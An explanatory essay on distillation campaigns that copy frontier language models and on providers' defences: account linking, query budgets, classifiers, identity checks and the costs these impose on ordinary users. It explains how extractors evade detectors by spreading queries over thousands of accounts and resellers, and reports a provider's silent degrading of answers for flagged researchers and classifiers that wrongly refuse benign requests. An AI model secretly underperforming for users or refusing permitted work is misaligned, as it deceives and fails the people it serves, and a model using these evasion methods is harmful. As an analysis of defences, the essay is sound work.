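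Comparing every pair of accounts can also produce many false links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false links. Links also form chains. If account A shares a card with B, B shares an address with C, and C shares a template with D, a simple program puts all four in one group, although A and D have nothing in common.

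A provider can avoid many of these errors by starting with a few accounts it already suspects and looking for related ones. OpenAI investigated the accounts behind the 16,000 requests and found related prompt patterns in a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Nearly three quarters of the cluster was outside the group OpenAI first noticed.

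Extractors try to hide the links between their accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba disguised its accounts' network locations and payment details. US agencies have also described systems that send every request through one central point and automatically strip identifying metadata, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. It's harder to disguise what the accounts are asking for. An extractor that wants to copy a model's programming ability can vary the wording of its questions, but it still needs a large number of answers about programming.

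### Judging the combined sequence

Once the provider has linked the accounts, it can order their queries by time and treat them as one sequence. A query budget then applies to the total, and a detector has many more queries to analyze. HODA needed at least 50 queries to reach a decision in its tests, so four queries from one user would have given it little evidence, but the 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent 16,000 queries in total.

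The same applies to the coverage limit in the earlier example with 4,096 groups of pictures. If an extractor divides 2,000 varied pictures equally among ten accounts, each account's 200 pictures fall into about 195 groups, or 4.8% of the total. That is slightly less than the share used by the factory that photographed only its own circuit boards, so every account stays under the 15% limit. Together the accounts have used about 1,580 groups, or 39%. The service has to count each group once for the whole client, because adding up the ten percentages would count some groups more than once and give 48%.

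A service that can't tell which accounts belong to the same client can still make their answers harder to combine. B4B does this by transforming the answers differently for each account.

Language models have no fixed set of groups, but their providers can look for repetition. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but the company became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

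If a provider links accounts because their prompts are similar, that similarity isn't further evidence that the group is copying the model. Ten thousand customers of a popular program for writing job applications would also send nearly identical instructions. The provider needs separate evidence, such as false names on the accounts or stolen payment cards.

Linking accounts also takes time, because they must be active before the provider can see that they behave alike. At the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, an extractor would reach the 16 million exchanges of the February disclosure in less than six days. OpenAI's campaign began on 1 July at a low volume, rose sharply on 24 July and ended by 28 July. The provider therefore always links the accounts after some extraction has taken place, and the extractor can keep what it has already collected.

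Banning the whole group does more damage than closing accounts one at a time. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove them together. OpenAI also acts against the entire network once it confirms a violation, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish account of the company's November post. In 2026, OpenAI acted against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace increased noticeably over the summer.

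When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Bans against such a client work mostly by raising its costs. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $10 to set up. If it lasts for 670 exchanges, it adds 1.5 cents to the price of each exchange, or about $240,000 for 16 million exchanges. If the provider closes each account after 50 exchanges, the client needs 320,000 accounts, which cost $3.2 million. A large company might still pay that, but it would also have to find convincing account details for all 320,000.

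### Identity checks

A provider can make new accounts harder to get by requiring proof of identity. Anthropic can ask for it when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February it had already tightened verification on the sign-up routes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because extractors most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI strengthened its controls on new accounts after the July campaign.

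Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but the provider must rely on its detectors to identify those accounts. The detectors may never flag an account that sends only two odd requests a day.

Identity checks also have trouble when extractors use genuine identities. Some extractors use stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software reach a model, and the company that owns the key would pass any check on its documents. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious connection to itself and used it to resell access to American models. A registered shell company also has genuine papers, so the provider would have to find out who controls it.

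Someone with a strong reason to return can usually find another identity. In a separate case in the September report, Anthropic banned a platform that gave scientists in unsupported regions hidden access to Claude. Its operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions under new names. The case did not involve distillation, but a banned extractor would likewise need a new name, a payment method and a connection to return.

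### What providers can tell each other

A client who spreads queries over several companies can look like a small customer to each of them. In mid-2026, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, wanted training material on cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, it used another American company's model to solve cybersecurity problems and Claude to grade the solutions, so neither provider could see the whole process in its own records.

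Companies can exchange indicators, which are details such as network addresses or prompt patterns that other providers can search for. Anthropic says partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped confirm some of its February attributions. OpenAI shared its July findings through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. An early example came in autumn 2024, when Microsoft's security team noticed accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Both companies then blocked them, The Decoder reported.

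The US government joined this work in 2026. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House also planned to share what it knew with American AI companies.

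In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

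They described clients who divide their work among the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. When a provider blocks one route, the client's software automatically switches to another. Some client companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each query.

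The agencies recommend monitoring for signs of this. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* lists four of them:

- People log into one account from many network addresses and with different software.
- An account is active day and night without the breaks a person would take.
- Usage is out of proportion to the subscription.
- A new account uses its full allowance immediately instead of building up gradually.

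Sometimes many people share one subscription, which is the reverse of the usual problem of one client using many accounts. If a programmer typically sends 300 requests a day, twenty programmers sharing a subscription meant for one would send 6,000. A provider can notice this without reading any prompts. Continuous use has become a weaker sign of sharing, though, since a single programmer can now leave a coding agent running overnight.

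The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their records. This would help most with clients like Zhipu, whose activity makes sense only when the records are combined. But an aggregator that removes its customers' details before passing on their requests has to keep those details itself so that they can be compared.

### Resellers and second-hand conversations

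A group of linked accounts doesn't always belong to one client. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so people there often reach it through resellers, which the agencies and Anthropic call transfer stations. A reseller creates thousands of accounts and sends its customers' requests through them. Anthropic reported that in February one network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Fraudulent accounts in an unsupported country are therefore evidence of resale, but not necessarily of extraction.

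Mixing weakens any test that looks at the whole group. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary requests and 30% of an extractor's, and the provider investigates any group with more than 10%. If a twentieth of a reseller's traffic comes from an extractor, the detector flags

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

of the total, and the group passes. The provider would have to separate the reseller's customers again, using only the content and timing of their requests.

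Shared accounts also make it harder to tell which company is responsible. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. A provider can ban the whole network without knowing which company sent which requests, but it needs to know this before publishing a separate total for each company.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers were asking about their own work, so the queries themselves were genuine, and only the network of accounts could reveal what Moonshot was doing.

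An extractor can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts of conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' conversations. Everyone who queried Claude may have been a benign client, and SenseTime never appeared in the logs. Restricting query sequences cannot prevent this, however well the provider links accounts. The provider could only forbid intermediaries to keep or sell transcripts, and cut off those it caught doing so.

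Some useful distillation needs so few answers that one account could collect them in the course of normal work without attracting attention. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one project from 2024, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and, with translations, turned them into 10,750 examples for further training of a Qwen model.

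### Who did it, and how much it helped

The accusations depend on evidence that the companies and agencies themselves hold. Anthropic says it made its attributions with high confidence, but outsiders can't inspect the metadata it used. Metadata that matched named employees would be strong evidence. It is weaker evidence that a campaign matches a company's public product plans, because competitors often work on the same things at the same time.

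OpenAI was more cautious in attributing the July campaign. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but didn't know whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

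The joint advisory carries the authority of the NSA, CISA and FBI but contains little that a reader can check, and one of its claims can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 not until that August. The agencies may have carelessly merged several campaigns, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

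China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters' American source. It is also disputed whether distillation is theft, which is a separate question from the use of false names and stolen cards. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that "theft" is inaccurate because a distiller doesn't take the model's parameters or code, and that copyright doesn't cover what it does take.

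Establishing how much the copied answers helped is harder than establishing who collected them. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open language model Olmo 3, examined the February figures. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is substantial compared with the roughly 20 billion his own team used for the stage of training in which Olmo 3 learned to imitate examples. But he didn't think the copied answers were a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities, partly because learning from another model's answers is difficult and sometimes makes the student model worse.

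The later disclosures weaken the part of Lambert's argument that depends on volume. Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

His other argument, which doesn't depend on volume, is that the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts at a problem can't replace their own. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes an opposing effect, in which a student that has first imitated a stronger model can solve more problems during reinforcement learning and so learns from more advanced successes. Both effects are plausible, and the question is how much of the initial advantage from imitation remains after reinforcement learning.

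According to OKDIARIO, after reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiment, the student trained on exact reasoning did better than the student trained on summaries only at the highest level of computation tested, and did worse with less computation. This is weak evidence that later training can erase some of what a student gains from better examples. Both students had learned from the same teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how either would have done without one.

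A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

We can't decide between them from the number of exchanges, because not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, but only the accused companies have the data to do that for their own models.

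## What the restrictions cost ordinary users

No deployed defence is perfectly complete in Karchmer's sense, so in practice one has to measure how much less useful each one makes the service for benign clients. One can measure how many benign requests the service refuses, how many benign clients it refuses repeatedly, how much error it adds to the remaining answers, and how much extra time and money its customers spend. A defence can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

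### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million benign requests a day, and its classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request. It then wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day. Suppose also that about one request in 1,000 comes from an extractor, which adds roughly 10,000 requests, and that the classifier catches 90% of them. The share of flags that are correct is

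9,000/(9,000 + 10,000) = 47%.

More than half of the blocked requests are therefore benign, although the classifier passes 99.9% of benign requests. This happens because benign requests outnumber the others by a thousand to one. The result changes a lot with the amount of extraction:

| Share of requests from extractors | Extraction requests caught | Benign requests blocked | Flags that are correct |
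|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 90,900 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |

As a provider drives extractors away, its flags become less reliable. If extraction falls by 90%, from one request in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the service still blocks 10,000 benign requests a day, but only 8% of its flags are correct.

Heavy users also get most of the wrongful blocks. If one request in 1,000 is wrongly blocked, a user who sends ten requests a day would be blocked about once every 100 days. A programmer whose coding assistant sends 300 requests a day would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, since 1 − 0.999^300 = 0.26.

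In October 2026, Anthropic claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its safeguards against distillation, The Straits Times reported. The article doesn't give the denominator, but for a classifier that screens requests, it is presumably the number of benign requests.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company had already used this design against attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. Anthropic explains that the first classifier can be allowed more false positives because its flags lead to another check instead of a refusal. If it flagged 5% of benign requests and the second classifier wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the service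 would refuse 0.1% of benign requests and would have to run the second classifier on only 5% of them.

### Waiting for more evidence

A service can also wait for several flags before acting against an account, as with the image detectors. Suppose the 10 million benign requests come from 100,000 accounts and the extractor has 100 accounts, with every account sending 100 requests. The service answers every request but suspends any account that receives ten flags within ten days.

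A benign account sends 1,000 requests in ten days and collects one flag on average. If flags are independent, its chance of collecting the ten that lead to suspension is about one in nine million, so the service would almost certainly suspend none of the 100,000 benign accounts. An extractor's account would reach ten flags after about 11 requests, so the extractor's 100 accounts would get about 1,100 answers in total before losing access. If the service blocked single requests instead of suspending accounts, they would get 1,000 answers every day.

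But flags on the same account often have the same cause. Suppose 100 of the benign accounts belong to researchers who test language models, and the classifier flags 5% of their requests. The false-positive rate over all benign requests can still be 0.1%, because these accounts send only a thousandth of those requests. Each researcher would now collect ten flags in about two days.

| | Benign clients affected | Share of actions that are correct |
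|---|---|---:|
| Blocking single requests | 10,000 requests a day | 47% |
| Suspending accounts, flags independent | Almost certainly none | Nearly 100% |
| Suspending accounts, with 100 unusual researchers | 100 accounts | 50% |

In the last case, the service spares almost all its customers an occasional blocked request but shuts out a whole profession. Raising the limit to 100 flags would still catch the extractor's accounts without blocking the researchers, who collect about 50 flags in ten days. But the extractor could spread the same requests over 20,000 accounts. Each account would send only five requests in ten days and stay well under either limit, so the service would have to link the accounts to catch the extractor.

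A provider that acts early limits what an extractor collects but has less evidence to judge by. Anthropic closed some fraudulent accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. For a benign client, losing an account is much worse than losing one answer, so a provider can't compare closing accounts with withholding single answers just by counting mistakes.

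### Paying for a refusal

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests its safeguards block, even when Claude produces no answer. Clubic reports that the charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive, and that Anthropic acknowledges its filters can reject legitimate requests.

Charging for blocked requests affects extractors far more than most customers. An extractor that succeeds once in 100 attempts pays for 100 requests per success instead of one. A benign client that loses 0.1% of its requests pays about 0.1% more for each answer, while one of the researchers in the example, who loses 5%, pays about 5% more. These figures assume that a blocked request costs as much as an answered one. They are probably too high, since a blocked request produces no output to charge for.

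Even a small charge makes customers pay for the provider's errors. Refunding the charge for requests that the provider later recognises as benign would remove most of this cost. Extractors would gain little from refunds, because to get one they would have to ask a person to look at their requests.

A refusal can be a bigger problem for the user than the charge. If the filter blocks one step of a 200-step automated task, the task may stop until somebody notices and restarts it. Anthropic has given developers advice about different safety filters, those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It advised them to write software that detects a block, retries with the older Sonnet 4 and records the incident, and to contact support if they think the filter was wrong. Customers who do this get answers to blocked queries from an older model and have extra software to maintain.

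### Software that has to change

Preserved thinking, Anthropic's check for edited conversations, doesn't determine why a client made an edit. Anthropic says such edits have legitimate uses, and that replacing old messages with a summary is probably the most common reason developers need to change their software.

Temporary reminders are another common reason for rejected requests. Suppose a coding assistant opens files in a loop. After each batch, the developer's software adds the line "You haven't updated the user in a while," then deletes it before the next request so that reminders don't pile up. The deletion changes the earlier conversation, so the service rejects the request. Anthropic tells developers to send the reminder as a special message that expires by itself and to leave the expired copies where they are.

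This may take only a few lines of code, but the developer first has to find the edit. The recommended method is to record the exact requests over several turns and check that the shared parts are byte-for-byte identical. Automatically retrying a failed request doesn't help, because the same request will fail again. Several of the replacement features, including the expiring reminders, were still in beta when Anthropic introduced the check. They are also specific to Anthropic, so a program that works with several companies' models may need separate code for Claude.

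Developers who replace the whole conversation with one summary don't have to change anything. According to Anthropic, a single summary works about as well as more elaborate schemes for most tasks.

A developer who can't change the software immediately can have the service drop the affected reasoning and answer without it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the dropped text, but the model may have to redo the lost reasoning. Suppose output costs five times as much as input per token, and the service drops 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The customer saves the price of 10,000 input tokens, which pays for 2,000 tokens of new reasoning. If the model needs 6,000 tokens to redo the reasoning, the customer pays for the other 4,000 and waits for all 6,000. This can recur with every request that contains an edit, and Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can significantly increase output and shouldn't be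 a permanent setting.

Changing accounts has a similar effect on models that tie reasoning to an account. If someone switches accounts mid-session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, the next response is slower and uses more tokens, unless the accounts are linked.

The computing puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed delay every client a little, whereas nearly all the burden of preserved thinking falls on developers who edit conversations. Those who adapt also benefit, because when the start of a conversation stays the same, the service can reuse its earlier processing of that text, which makes the next request cheaper and faster.

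### Answers altered without notice

A developer who gets an error at least knows that something has gone wrong. But in their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies also "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less from their campaigns. A developer wrongly suspected of distillation might not notice the change.

As with D-ADD's random labels, a wrongly suspected client would receive worse answers without knowing it. In the base-rate example, the service would send benign clients 10,000 altered answers a day. A programmer might build on faulty code, or a scientist might repeat a calculation several times and blame their own data. Because neither would know to complain, the provider would lose its best source of information about false positives.

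Extractors may cope better with altered answers than wrongly suspected customers do. The same advisory describes Chinese companies with sophisticated systems for evaluating answer quality and detecting countermeasures. Someone who collects a million answers has good reason to build such a system, but a customer who asks one question usually trusts the reply.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried a form of silent alteration for a different purpose. The software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the system card of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and safeguards. According to the card, Claude would become less effective at work on frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, through methods that included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and adding a small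 number of specially trained parameters. Users would not see when this happened, but the safeguards against distillation were visible, as were those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

Anthropic estimated that the silent safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1 = 0.3). The share would have been smaller for organisations that sent more traffic. A rate that is negligible across the whole service can therefore be high for the few customers affected, and the service doesn't tell them.

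Anthropic reversed the policy within days, after an outcry from researchers. It said that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would receive a reason. In its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them. It had used an invisible one, which could be targeted more narrowly, to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely.

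Anthropic's original reasoning is partly persuasive. A secret safeguard gives an extractor less to adapt to, and if it makes fewer mistakes, it harms fewer people. But only the provider can count those mistakes, and each one may do more damage because the customer acts on the answer. The advisory's recommendation three months later has the same problem, and the advisory's opening summary contains no suggestion for how a wrongly suspected client could find out or appeal.

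A service can also use visible and silent measures together. In an earlier account of its safeguards, Anthropic described adding instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier suspects that a user is trying to produce spam or malware. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, which revealed that the service silently added definitions of invented tools to the system prompt during sessions. They count this as a defence against distillation, but it would also have applied to ordinary programmers.

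### When everyone gets a worse answer

Other defences alter the answers to all clients, which avoids wrongly suspecting anyone but gives everyone worse answers. In the range that Libon and colleagues studied, using antidistillation sampling to lower a student model's accuracy by about 40% also lowered the original model's by about 20%.

A customer who gets a wrong answer can ask again. Suppose the altered model solves 70% of mathematics problems and every attempt has the same chance of success. The customer needs an average of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts per problem, or about 7,500 requests to solve the 5,231 problems in the experiment. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the extractor the same number of requests, because a provider can't limit extractors to fewer requests than its own defence makes customers send. They call this number the matched-utility budget.

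With this budget, student models trained on answers from the more heavily altered models recovered nearly all the accuracy the defence was meant to remove. Stronger alteration makes customers repeat their requests more often, so an extractor can also make more requests without standing out. Libon and colleagues estimated the number of attempts only from problems the model solved within 16 attempts, so the true budget would have been larger.

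The extractor could also tell which requests to repeat, because its problems came from a public collection with known answers. Many customers can't tell, because they don't already know the answers to their questions, and they may accept a wrong one.

Customers lose more than accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) applies a milder version of the same idea to reasoning text. It warns that stronger settings can make the model less accurate or fluent, and that too strong a defence can make its reasoning harder to read and reduce users' trust. *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives a reason to expect such losses. Answers, corrections of errors and feedback on proposed solutions all help customers, but an extractor can also collect them as training data.

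Libon and colleagues also worry about companies and governments relying on a defence whose assumptions nobody has stated. A provider may wrongly believe it is protected, stop looking for a better defence, and keep giving its customers worse answers without gaining any protection. Libon and colleagues tested only one method of altering answers, not classifiers that refuse requests or checks on edited conversations, but the same caution would apply if a provider gave only a percentage for those defences.

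### Who counts as a benign client

Studies of image classifiers usually measure usefulness by running the defence on the original model's test set. These pictures come from the same collection as the training data, so they are about as typical as a customer's pictures could be. HODA's main tests used this method. One of PRADA's false-positive figures excludes the self-driving car.

Average accuracy can hide such clients. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is 90% accurate, and a defence gives random labels to the 2% of customers whose cameras produce unusual pictures. The average accuracy becomes

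0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 10% = 88.4%.

If the restrictions make the service useless for 2% of customers and don't affect the rest, a paper could report this as an average loss of 1.6 percentage points, which sounds acceptable. A study that takes its benign traffic only from the test set leaves these unusual customers out of the average.

Language models also raise the problem of deciding what a good answer is. Mathematics problems are convenient for experiments because they have one correct result, but they can't show whether a defence makes a letter clumsier or an explanation harder to follow. *DistillGuard* used another language model to grade answers to more open questions. The student had started from that same model, which the paper lists as a possible source of bias.

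A more informative evaluation would report a separate false-positive rate for each of several kinds of customer. It would also track whether whole tasks succeed, because a coding assistant that gets 199 answers and one refusal may still fail to fix a bug. Providers have the records to do this, but academic researchers mostly have to simulate customers.

### Keeping records of what customers ask

A defence that evaluates sequences of queries has to store some information about earlier queries. Some companies ask their provider for zero retention, which means that the provider doesn't store their prompts or its answers after responding. A provider that keeps this promise can't later search those prompts for a newly discovered pattern. If it exempts these customers from monitoring, people trying to copy the model will want the same terms.

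A provider can keep less revealing records. A classifier could judge each request as it arrives and store only the result, and a coverage budget like B4B's needs only a list of the groups that a client's queries have fallen into. But even a list of topics could reveal that a law firm had suddenly started asking about bankruptcy. Whether a zero-retention promise allows such a list depends on how the contract defines the data.

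Linking accounts requires more personal information, and comparing records between companies, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, would let more companies see which accounts resemble each other. Comparing records could also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a university's network address as suspicious and the others act on it, the university could lose access to several models at once, and each company could refer the university's complaint to another.

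A provider's investigations can involve reading queries from people who never signed up with it. Anthropic found that Moonshot was forwarding its customers' queries to Claude. The Tribune reports that one query, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese military, was a request for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance. Many people will be glad that this was noticed, but Anthropic could describe the query only because it had examined what a user of another company's product had typed. The other customers whose queries Moonshot forwarded presumably didn't know that Anthropic could read them.

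Some restrictions need little monitoring or improve privacy. Checking for edits doesn't require the provider to study a client's habits, and tying encrypted reasoning to an account protects any private details in that reasoning if a transcript leaks.

### Auditors, researchers and makers of synthetic data

AI News lists three hallmarks of a distillation campaign: large volumes of requests in specific areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that would be useful for training. A good audit can have all three. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model treats loan applicants differently because of their names. They write 500 applications and submit each with 20 different names, which makes 10,000 almost identically worded requests on one narrow subject.

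The auditor could ask the provider for an exemption, but then the provider would know who was testing its model and when, and could treat those requests with special care. The audit would then be less convincing. Researchers who compare models on standard tests face the same problem, because those tests cover many subjects with a fixed template.

Companies also use language models to make synthetic data, artificial examples for training or testing other software. A shop might generate 50,000 invented complaints to train a small program that sends real ones to the right department. The provider's terms determine whether this is allowed, and that may depend on whether the program competes with the provider's own products. The provider may not be able to tell from the requests alone whether it does.

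Students, security researchers and start-ups face stricter identity checks, which add to their burden. Students and start-ups are also the legitimate customers least likely to have a long payment history or a legal department to handle an appeal.

Researchers who build language models face a more direct restriction. After the change in June, a user whom Claude Fable 5 flagged for frontier development could see that an older model was answering, but still didn't get the better one. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that this would slow AI development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, replied that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier work and let everybody else have access. His proposal would hardly slow down competitors who were already close behind, but the restriction does benefit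 the provider, whose own staff can keep using a tool that outside researchers lose, whether the justification is safety or protection from copying.

### The providers' reply

Most customers probably don't notice the restrictions. Anthropic says that people who use Claude.ai, Claude Code or its office assistant, Claude Cowork, don't have to change anything for preserved thinking, because these products handle the encrypted reasoning themselves. Developers whom the check affects can usually get the same result another way.

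The providers also repeat their argument that copies lack the originals' safeguards, which Anthropic makes in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI gives the example of an attacker who distils a model's cyber capabilities and then uses the copy for attacks that the original would have refused to help with.

Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, which it says Zhipu developed with cyber capabilities extracted from leading American models. According to The Tribune, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weights model (one that anyone can download) so far. The assessment supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but it doesn't establish how much of the model's ability came from Claude, or how much less dangerous the model would have been if Anthropic had introduced its restrictions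 earlier.

The defences also cost the providers money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and several trillion tokens of paid traffic from distillation campaigns. This suggests that it takes the threat seriously, though a company might accept the same loss to keep competitors from catching up. Even customers who share its concern about cyberattacks may want to know how often it blocks people like them, and they can't learn that from an average over all requests.
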